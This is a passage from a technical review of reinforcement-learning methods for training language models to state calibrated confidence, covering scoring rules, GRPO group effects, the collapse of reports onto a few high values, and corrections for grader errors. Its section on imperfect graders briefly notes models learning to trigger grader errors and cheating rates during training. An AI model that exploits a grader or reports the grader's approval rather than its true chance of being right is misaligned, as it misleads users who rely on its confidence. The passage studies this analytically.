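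In some runs, the combined reward lowered accuracy little or not at all, which would also be hard to explain if the conflict were general. Examples are the original runs by Damani and colleagues and those by Fan and colleagues at the two smaller sizes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training with GRPO and a confidence reward given only after the whole response. This training reduced confident errors without lowering reasoning accuracy. Measurements inside the model suggested that it already held a signal about its own correctness, and that training mostly changed how it turned this signal into a number, which would leave its reasoning largely unchanged.

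Reasoning about uncertainty may also help the answer, which is an argument against complete separation. Fan and colleagues have their model write an analysis of what could be wrong after each answer. In their own method, which reads the confidence from token probabilities, removing this analysis lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 70.9%, but they compared only one run of each version.

### What should the confidence aim at?

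A single grade is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Ma and colleagues therefore also use the group's accuracy, which is much steadier. If seven of ten responses are right, for example, the group's accuracy is 0.7. DCPO's target for a response is the average of the group's accuracy and the response's own grade, and the reward is minus the absolute difference between the reported confidence and this target.

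Tan and colleagues point out that such a reward is not a proper score. Suppose that p = 0.7, that the group's accuracy is also 0.7, and that the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Average absolute error is smallest when the model reports the median of the targets, which is 0.85 because 70% of them are 0.85. Average squared error is instead smallest at the mean, which is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7.

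| Target | Best report, absolute error | Best report, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Own grade | 1 | 0.7 |
| Half own grade, half group accuracy | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Group accuracy | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the half-and-half target, the best report under absolute error is p/2 when p is below one half and (1 + p)/2 when p is above it, so the best report jumps from about 0.25 to about 0.75 as p passes one half.

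Absolute error can also mislead when the target is the group's accuracy alone, because the model can't always tell which questions are hard. Suppose questions of some type include 60% that the model always gets right and 40% that it always gets wrong, and the model can't tell them apart. The honest report is 0.6. Whatever the weights, the target is 1 for 60% of the responses and 0 for the rest, so the median target is 1 and a report of 1 minimises the expected absolute error.

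Fan and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happened when they trained models with DCPO on programming problems. If a model reports only 0 and 1, its ECE and its Brier penalty both equal the share of answers it classifies wrongly. For the DCPO models trained on programming, both were 0.153 on programming problems and 0.205 on mathematics problems. For RLCR, the ECE on programming was 0.075 and the Brier penalty was 0.146. The DCPO models trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.217 and a Brier penalty of 0.198, so they must have used some intermediate values.

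The measured results don't fully match the algebra. When Ma and colleagues varied the weights, the ECE was 0.138 with only the response's own grade as the target, 0.128 with the equal mix and 0.209 with only the group's accuracy. In theory, using only the response's own grade should give the highest ECE, since it rewards the model for reporting only 0 or 1. However, these extreme reports add little calibration error if the model can recognise the many questions that it nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

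Squared error fixes the median problem but leaves another. Two responses to the same question can differ in quality, and a careful model may be able to see the difference. Let μ be the probability that a particular response is right, given everything written in it, and let p be the model's average accuracy on the question. If the response's own grade has weight γ in the target, Fan and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that the best report under squared error is

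λμ + (1 − λ)p, where λ = γ + (1 − γ)/G

for a group of G responses. On average this equals p, so the reports are right for the question as a whole. But each one shrinks towards the question's average.

With equal weights and eight responses, λ is 0.56. Suppose two thirds of the responses to a question have a 95% chance of being right and the rest have a 20% chance, so that p = 0.7. The best reports are then about 0.84 and 0.42, which is too cautious for the good responses and too confident for the bad ones. Larger groups don't help, because λ falls towards 0.5 as the group grows. The benefit is a less noisy target, whose variance for a given question is about a third of the variance of a single grade.

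Fan and colleagues accept this tradeoff in their method, which uses squared error. They tried three weights, with one run each. The equal mix gave the lowest Brier penalty in both mathematics and programming, although using only the response's own grade gave a lower ECE on programming. Neither they nor Ma and colleagues report a version of DCPO that keeps the separate tokens but scores the written confidence with an ordinary Brier penalty on the response's own grade. That version would restore the proper score without shrinkage, but its signal would be noisier.

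### When the target depends on the other responses

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless only if a response doesn't affect the other responses' rewards. A confidence target built from the group's accuracy violates this condition, because one more right answer raises the target for every response in the group.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* derives how mean-centred GRPO treats any reward that depends on the other responses in the group. To maximise the group's total reward, an update should count a response's effect on its own reward plus its effect on the others' rewards. Mean-centred GRPO instead gives the second effect a weight of −1/(K − 1) for a group of K responses. It therefore favours responses that lower the others' rewards, as in a tournament where only relative standing matters. As K grows, the weight approaches zero but stays negative. When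 a reward depends only on its own response, the second effect is zero and the update is correct.

The error can be large. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model answered survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and the reward was highest when its answers matched that country's actual distribution of opinion. With two responses per question, GRPO trained the model to give the majority answer almost every time, raising its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. An update that counted the effect on the other response with the right sign reduced the error to 0.08. With eight responses per question, GRPO's error was 0.18, still more than twice that of the corrected update.

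The paper doesn't discuss confidence targets, but the theorem applies to them. Suppose a group has eight responses, every token in a response shares the same advantage, and the target is DCPO's equal mix. If one answer changes from right to wrong, the group's accuracy falls by 1/8 and the targets of the other seven responses fall by 1/16. If those seven are overconfident, their rewards also fall by 1/16. This lowers the group's mean reward and raises the wrong answer's advantage by about 0.05, so the update gives that answer a little credit for making the others look worse calibrated. The effect is small compared with the 0.88 that the answer loses for being wrong, but it matters more when the confidence reward has more weight.

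DCPO avoids the tournament effect by rewarding the answer tokens and the confidence tokens separately. The confidence targets depend on the grades, which are fixed once the answers are complete. The confidence a response then reports doesn't affect any other response's reward, so the group's mean is again a harmless baseline for the confidence tokens. The answer tokens get an ordinary reward for their own correctness alone. Separating the tokens doesn't correct the absolute error or the shrinkage, which are properties of the reward itself.

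This protection isn't available when confidence is measured by agreement among the sampled answers, because there are no confidence tokens to separate. Each answer also changes the measured confidence of the others, so the comparison level itself needs correcting. One way is to recompute the other responses' rewards as if the response in question were not in the group, and compare its reward with those.

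## Why do the reported numbers stay at a few high values?

The update uses only the confidences the model samples, so a model that almost never writes "0.4" can hardly learn when 0.4 is the right report. Untrained language models write a few high numbers most of the time, and training with a proper scoring rule often just moves them from one of these numbers to another.

The two competing explanations are the confidences that the model tends to write before training and the practice of sampling the confidence as text. Each explanation has led to a remedy that works, so it is hard to tell which is right.

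### How narrow the reports are

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten responses to each of about 37,000 mathematics questions from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. Most wrong answers also had high confidence.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, with DCPO and with CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers. During training, the ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models became less overconfident on average without getting better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

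Results were better on test questions, where RLCR raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. The difference between training and test results may come from a filter in these runs, which discarded every training group whose answers were all right or all wrong. Benchmarks include very easy questions and questions too hard for the model, and a model can raise its AUROC just by telling those apart.

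Even so, the trained model's confidence varied only weakly with difficulty. RLCR's accuracy dropped by 39.1 percentage points, from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.8% on the harder MinervaMath, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7 points. On MinervaMath, its mean confidence was about 75%, but only 52% of its answers were correct.

The filter could also explain part of this, though the researchers don't discuss the possibility. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, only 82% of its answers are right in groups of eight with at least one wrong answer. If it gets a question right 10% of the time, 18% of its answers are right in groups of eight with at least one right answer. Training on the groups that pass the filter therefore moves the best-scoring report towards one half for both easy and hard questions.

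### Why rare reports stay rare

Suppose the model has written its reasoning and answer, and the answer is correct with probability p. The model now chooses among confidences c₁, c₂ and so on, with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. Each probability depends on a logit ηᵢ, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The expected Brier reward for reporting cᵢ is

uᵢ = −(cᵢ − p)² − p(1 − p)

and the model's average reward is J = π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + …

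Raising ηᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and decreases every other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

The push towards a report is its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability (Proposition 1 of the paper), so even a much better report gets almost no push if the model rarely writes it.

When p = 0.4 and a model writes only 0.95 or 0.4, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.4 increases the expected penalty by 0.55², or 0.3025. The push towards 0.4 is therefore 0.3025 × π(1 − π), where π is the probability of writing 0.4.

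| Probability of writing 0.4 | Push towards 0.4 | Chance that a group of eight contains a 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.076 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.027 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.8% |

With 99% of the probability on 0.95, about 92% of groups contain no 0.4 and so give no information about it. If the model follows this gradient with a fixed step size, it takes about eight times as long to raise the probability of 0.4 from 1% to 50% as from 10% to 50%.

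Adding a third option shows why models drift from one favourite value to another. Suppose the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.79, 0.9 with probability 0.20 and 0.4 with probability 0.01, and that 0.4 is exactly right. The push towards 0.9 is 0.0078 and the push towards 0.4 is 0.0029. The update favours 0.9 almost three times as strongly because 0.9 is a slight improvement that the model samples often. Average confidence falls, which lowers the ECE, but it falls for right and wrong answers alike.

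The proposition explains slow progress but does not establish a permanent barrier. It assumes that each response's confidence has its own parameters. In a real model all questions share parameters, so a low confidence learned on one question can spread to others. Common optimizers also enlarge small gradients. The reinforcement learning runs lasted only 160 steps, and in a longer run the reported numbers might have moved away from the few high values.

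### Training a broad spread first

The same researchers propose CalibSFT, which adds supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate given text) before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the confidence in each with a mixed target like DCPO's. They then drew 349 responses for each of the 100 target values that occurred, so that the model practised writing every value equally often. The model learned to imitate the confidence in all the responses, but the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones.

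The table compares five methods with and without this stage. ReDoubt is the log-score method from *Rewarding Doubt*, applied here after training for correctness. C3RL is the method from *Scaling with Confidence*. Each cell shows the average result over eight benchmarks, first without CalibSFT and then with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
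|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| ReDoubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Every average improved, and accuracy rose by more than a percentage point on average. Repeated runs of RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds gave similar results. The reported values also stayed spread out after reinforcement learning. On the mathematics tests, the three most common values made up 68% of RLCR's reports without CalibSFT and 21% with it. On MinervaMath, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12 at the same accuracy.

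CalibSFT is not enough by itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which the model solves 95%, it raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, because the balanced data had taught the model to report low and middling confidence far more often than such easy problems justify. Training with RLCR afterwards brought the ECE back to 0.03.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from the breadth of the reports. The supervised stage also teaches the model which of its answers tend to be wrong, and that would be a better starting point even with few distinct values. A version trained without the balancing put 76% of its reports at the extremes of the scale, yet its AUROC was slightly higher than the balanced version's (0.82 versus 0.80). The researchers don't report reinforcement learning from that version, which would have shown whether the breadth matters. In another test, the model could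 write only "low", "medium" or "high", and CalibSFT still raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80, so at least some of the benefit doesn't depend on having many possible values.

Compute is another confound. Sampling the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 that the researchers give for 200 steps of RLCR. No RLCR run received the same extra compute. (Ten responses per question would cut the sampling to about 32 GPU-hours.)

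The order of training isn't new either. Tan and colleagues point out that SaySelf (2024) put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. A supervised start also doesn't always help. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), RLCR trained on mathematics after a supervised start ranked its mathematics answers better than RLCR without one, but it ranked answers in other subjects worse. Its accuracy in those subjects was also lower, at 50.0% compared with 56.6%.

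Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead encourage variety during reinforcement learning. Their method, CARE, gives a bonus for confidences in rarely used parts of the scale and another for values that few other responses share. They measure the share of answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5%. On mathematics, this share was 0.8% for RLCR and 42.4% for CARE. Ties at the top value can reduce the share because a user has to accept all of the tied answers or none.

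CARE also replaces the Brier penalty with a reward for placing right answers above a cut-off computed from many answers and wrong answers below it, so the gain isn't due to variety alone. A variety bonus also rewards an unusual number whether or not it is the true probability, so the total reward is no longer a proper scoring rule.

### The cost of sampling the number

Fan and colleagues locate the problem in the sampling. Let q be a sampled report with mean m and variance v, and let t be its target. Then

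average of (q − t)² = (m − t)² + v

When a model's reported confidence in the same answer varies, the variance adds to its expected Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model writes 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average report is correct, but its expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it always wrote 0.7.

The scoring rule rewards the model for always writing the same number in the same situation, because this avoids the penalty. But the model needs variety to discover better reports. As training reduces the variance, the model explores less, even if it has settled on the wrong number. The fault is therefore writing the same number after answers with very different chances of being right, rather than varying little on a single response.

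Their method, CREDO, doesn't sample a number. It adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the answer and a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, the confidence is

c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

where P is the probability that the model gives each token at that position. This is a continuous function of the model's parameters, so the training algorithm can differentiate the squared error (c − t)² directly, again with a mixed target. Ordinary reinforcement learning still trains the text.

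For an answer with a 40% chance of being right and a readout of 0.95, the average push on the difference between the two tokens' logits is 2(c − p)·c(1 − c), or 0.052. That is 17 times the push in the earlier example with 99% of the probability on 0.95, and every response contributes it. But at a readout of 0.999, the push is only 0.0012, which is smaller than in the earlier example, so a readout can get stuck near certainty too.

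The table adds CREDO to the previous section's comparison of Qwen3-8B models. The results are again averaged over three training runs, and each model was trained and tested on the same subject.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, programming | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
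| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO was the most accurate method and the best calibrated, though on programming it was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Part of its accuracy comes from a separate technique, which gives more weight to answers whose grade was far from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes. Without this weighting, accuracy on mathematics fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in a single run, while the ECE rose only from 0.094 to 0.122.

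Fan and colleagues also took the finished baseline models and, instead of using the sampled number as the confidence, averaged the possible digits weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the model trained for correctness from 0.775 to 0.864, higher than that of RLCR's sampled reports. The model's probabilities therefore contained information that its written numbers lost. But reading confidence this way doesn't replace training, because the ECE barely moved, from 0.199 to 0.192.

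Their attempt to separate the readout from the way it is trained is harder to interpret. With the two tokens but no regression, the ECE on mathematics was 0.262. In CREDO, the confidence reward depends on c and not on which of the two tokens the model samples. If the same was true here, the reward didn't favor either token. The result is indeed close to the 0.241 from a run with the calibration loss switched off. This variant therefore doesn't show how well reinforcement learning can train a readout.

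A simpler method did nearly as well as CREDO on mathematics. It attached a separate output, trained to predict correctness, to a model rewarded only for right answers, and reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902. Much of CREDO's calibration gain may therefore come from supervising a continuous output directly.

### Keeping the numbers without sampling them

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, kept the written numbers but removed the sampling from training. Their model first answers a question. The method then reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence i/N, for example every whole percentage, and computes

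tokenized Brier score = sum over i of qᵢ·(y − i/N)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the exact average penalty over all the numbers the model might write. After a wrong answer, one update can shift probability from 0.95 to 0.4 even if the model has never written 0.4. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on the available number nearest to the true chance of being correct.

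Li and colleagues trained three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on HotpotQA. Training took four minutes and used 2,000 examples, with one response per question. The last two columns are averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
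| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The method doesn't train the model to answer better, and it slightly reduced Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA, from 36.2% to 33.2%. Llama also needed an extra loss term to stop it from sometimes omitting the confidence or repeating itself.

ConfTuner helps separate the two explanations because its average gradient is exactly the one in Proposition 1. A number with 1% probability still gets a push of only 0.003 in the earlier example, but every response delivers this push, instead of one group in thirteen. The results for Llama and Ministral suggest that a model can recover from a very overconfident start once the sampling noise is gone. Qwen's remaining error of 0.42 suggests that removing the noise isn't always enough. The task is also easier than reinforcement learning, since the method doesn't reward changes to the answers.

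### Poor start or sampled number?

The CalibSFT and CREDO experiments both trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions from the same collection, with eight responses per question. The table gives the ECE on each of the four test sets they share.

| Test set | RLCR, in the CREDO experiments | CREDO | RLCR, in the CalibSFT experiments | RLCR after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.039 |
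| AIME 2024 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.098 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.345 | 0.129 | 0.231 | 0.143 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.266 | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.120 |

The remedies reduce calibration error to similar levels, and the differences between them mean little because each AIME set has only 30 problems. After CalibSFT, the model still samples its confidence as text, yet its reports stay varied throughout reinforcement learning, so sampling doesn't make collapse inevitable. Sampling also seems to do little harm after a good start. In the CalibSFT experiments, replacing the sampled numbers with an average over digit probabilities raised the AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.877 and made the ECE slightly worse. This evidence suggests that the poor start is the main problem and that sampling noise is why reinforcement learning corrects it so slowly.

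CREDO's success doesn't show that the direct gradient alone made the difference, because CREDO also changes the starting distribution. Its two new tokens don't inherit the model's tendency to write 0.95, and this may have contributed to its success. Fan and colleagues also applied regression to the old digits, which keeps the starting distribution but removes the sampling. The ECE was 0.251 and the AUROC only 0.671. This is weak evidence that the starting distribution is to blame, because something else probably went wrong in that run. The model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.886 when they read its digits in the same way, so regression made the ranking worse than no confidence training at all.

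A cleaner experiment would test the two remedies separately and together in four runs, using the same questions, prompt and confidence target, and leaving out CREDO's extra weighting of surprising answers. Two runs would start from the original model and two from a model with a broad spread of confidences. In each pair, one model would sample a number and learn from a Brier reward, while the other would use a two-token readout and learn by regression. Before training, the readout would need to match the average of the sampled numbers so that it didn't start with an advantage.

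If the start causes the problem, the sampled numbers should do about as well as the readout after a broad start, and both should do poorly without one. If the sampling causes it, the readout should do well from either start, and the sampled numbers should do worse than the readout even after a broad start.

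## What does the model report when the grader makes mistakes?

When the grader makes mistakes, a model maximizes its average reward by reporting the probability that the grader will accept its answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if a string match rejects 40% of correct answers because of their wording, a model that is always right does best by reporting 0.6.

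The simplest grading errors are random. The grader accepts each wrong answer with probability α and rejects each right one with probability β, whatever the question or the wording. (Errors that the grader shares with the model, or that the model learns to trigger, work differently.)

### The best report under random errors

If an answer is correct with probability p, the grader accepts it with probability

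a = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p

A strictly proper rule rewards the model most for reporting a. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, the best reports are:

| Chance that the answer is correct | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.185 |
| 0.50 | 0.525 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | 0.908 |

The model reports too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. When most answers are wrong, the grader has many chances to accept a wrong answer and few to reject a right one. The two kinds of error balance when α(1 − p) = βp, which gives p = α/(α + β), or two thirds here. The grader's errors move every report from the true p towards this value by a fraction α + β of the distance, here 15%.

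Random errors leave the order of the reports unchanged as long as α + β is below 1, so they don't affect a user who only ranks answers by confidence. They do make the reports less useful as probabilities, because no report can fall below α or rise above 1 − β. The errors also give the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, since the best expected combined reward, now a², still rises with p.

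The usual calibration test can't detect the distortion if it uses the same grader as training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* computes calibration error from an automated verifier's verdicts, and *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) defines calibration as agreement between confidence and a verifier's expected score. That definition counts a model as perfectly calibrated if it reports *a*, but not if it reports the true *p*.

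### How often graders are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for graders in a survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Rule-based graders, which compare the final answer with a reference answer, rarely accept a wrong answer in mathematics but often reject a right one, for example when the model writes "0.5" and the reference is "1/2". Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. On general science questions, rule-based graders accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders reject more correct answers as the model being trained gets stronger.

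Language models used as graders make both kinds of error, and the balance depends on the task. The table gives measured error rates for five graders and the best reports that follow from the formula. The first two rows come from the survey. The next two are reward models (models trained to score responses) tested on school mathematics in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), in which people checked the facts in 400 answers to general-knowledge questions.

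| Grader | α | β | Best report at p = 0.3 | Best report at p = 0.9 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Language model with a list of reference answers | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

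With AceMath-7B-RM as the grader, a model that is right nine times out of ten should learn to report a confidence of 0.55. The α values for the two reward models may be too low, because El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers by altering numbers in right ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

These rates can change with the grader's prompt, so an error rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in the prompt of a language model that graded answers to questions about videos. Examples skewed towards acceptance raised its acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards rejection left it close to the consensus.

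### Why more training doesn't help

Grading errors affect accuracy much less than they affect confidence. When the reward is for correctness alone, random errors multiply the expected mean-centred update by 1 − α − β. If this factor is positive, the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the theory in *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, predicts slower learning when the factor is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

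In one surveyed experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, while with clean rewards it reached 75.9%.

The same factor also narrows the spread of the best confidence reports. If that experiment had also trained confidence with a proper scoring rule, and the model couldn't tell which questions had flipped rewards, the best report would have been 0.4 + 0.2p for a question the model gets right with probability p. That is 0.59 for a question it gets right 95% of the time and 0.41 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Longer training would only bring the reports closer to these values.

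Accuracy doesn't always recover either. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with artificial grading errors, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more sampled responses per question.

No published study appears to have measured how grading errors in reinforcement learning affect stated confidence. Gupta and Joshi tabulate only accuracies, rewards and rates of cheating for training. A simple test would be to repeat an RLCR run with a known share of the grades flipped, then compare the learned confidence with the clean grades. Until someone does this, predictions of the model's stated confidence rest on the algebra and on the assumption that training gets close to the optimum.

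The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who measured confidence when the grader made errors but did not use reinforcement learning. They had two language models answer 300 questions and state a confidence for each answer. They then fitted standard recalibration curves, grading answers by exact match with the reference answers, and kept whichever version of the confidence had the lowest Brier penalty. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen versions scored 0.239 better than the original confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse when they were graded by humans.

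Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It therefore put accuracy at 48% instead of the true 82%, and the recalibration lowered the confidence to match the lower figure. If users accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, they would miss 57 correct answers per 100 with the recalibrated versions and avoid only 8 wrong ones. In a second sample of fresh questions, the loss was much smaller (0.017) and could have been due to chance.

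Feng and colleagues also give an exact formula for how grading errors affect such a comparison. An error on one answer shifts the difference between two Brier penalties by twice the gap between the two confidences. Wrongly rejecting an answer always favours the lower confidence, so these errors add up.

### Correcting the score

If both error rates are known, we can choose rewards that have the same average as those of a perfect grader. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the intended rewards for a right and a wrong answer with reported confidence q. We need a reward u for acceptance and a reward v for rejection such that

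(1 − β)u + βv = S(q, 1) and αu + (1 − α)v = S(q, 0)

The solution is

u = [(1 − α)S(q, 1) − βS(q, 0)] / (1 − α − β)

v = [(1 − β)S(q, 0) − αS(q, 1)] / (1 − α − β)

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction in 2013 for training classifiers on data with wrong labels. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) applied the idea to forecasting, defining a surrogate rule as one whose average score against a noisy outcome increases with a strictly proper score against the true outcome. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposed using such rules to score forecasts of whether scientific claims hold up, since the truth is often unavailable. It identified the remaining difficulty as finding a noisy outcome with known error rates.

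For the combined reward, the correction is especially simple. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward equals 2qy − q². We replace y with

(z − α) / (1 − α − β)

where z is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, an acceptance counts as 1.06 and a rejection as −0.12. At a reported confidence of 0.9, the rewards become 1.10 and −1.02, instead of 0.99 and −0.81. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 × 1.10 − 0.9 × 1.02 on average, which is −0.81, as it should be.

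The price is noise. At a fixed confidence, the variance of the corrected reward exceeds that of a perfect grader's reward by the factor

a(1 − a) / [(1 − α − β)² · p(1 − p)]

At p = 0.6, this is 1.4 for the rates in the example and 3.8 for the language model that graded MATH-500. At p = 0.95, the values are 2.4 and almost 13. The signal about confidence is already weak, as the group of four showed, so training with a poor grader may require many times more samples. If α + β = 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so no correction is possible.

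El Mansouri and colleagues used the correction in reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone. They point out that original GRPO cancels it. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that multiplies them. The combined reward would not lose the correction completely, since the q² term doesn't change with the verdict. But the division would still add bias, so the correction should be used with an update that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

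With artificial grading errors at rates α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% for clean grades. With real reward models, whose error rates were estimated from a fifth of the training data, accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. These experiments did not measure confidence.

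### Correcting the report instead

We can also leave the training alone and convert the reports afterwards. Solving the first formula for p gives

p = (a − α) / (1 − α − β)

With the example rates, a report of 0.908 becomes 0.95 and a report of 0.185 becomes 0.10. A report below α would become negative, so it has to be set to 0. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of inversion to test image classifiers when some of the labels are wrong. It estimates the true accuracy at each confidence level from the accuracy measured against those labels and a known error rate.

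The conversion adds no noise to training, and researchers can redo it whenever they get better estimates of the error rates. But it assumes that the model has learned to report a, and it multiplies any remaining error in the report by 1/(1 − α − β), which is 1.2 in the example and 2 for the language model on MATH-500. The model also still writes the unconverted number in its responses. If someone can convert the confidence before users see it, doing so is probably the better first choice.

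This is easier when the grader never accepts wrong answers, because only β is needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates β during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected, then corrects the update using only this rate. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough, and that accuracy with real graders rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

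### When error rates vary between questions

Both corrections assume that α and β are the same for every question. Suppose half of the questions have numerical answers and half have answers written in words, and the model is right 80% of the time on both kinds. The grader never accepts a wrong answer and accepts every right numerical answer, but it rejects 30% of right answers written in words. Someone who measures β over all the questions gets 0.15 and uses that value in the correction.

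| Answers | True chance | Best report, uncorrected | Best report, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The correction makes the average reported confidence right, but it also makes the model overconfident in numerical answers, where its reports had been exact. The model still reports higher confidence in numerical answers than in verbal ones, although it is right equally often on both.

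Real graders vary at least this much. One grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a language model that works without reference answers, rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was grading got stronger. Error rates measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end.

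*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested corrections to the training update when grading errors depended on the question, and found no significant gain in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi add that one of these corrections failed even with the true average error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts and left to future work the use of separate rates for different kinds of question. Separate rates would fix the example above, but they require a set of carefully graded answers for each kind of question.

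Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training. The same sample would also work for checking the model's reported confidence, because it shows directly how often the model is right at each level.

### Can a better grader make confidence worse?

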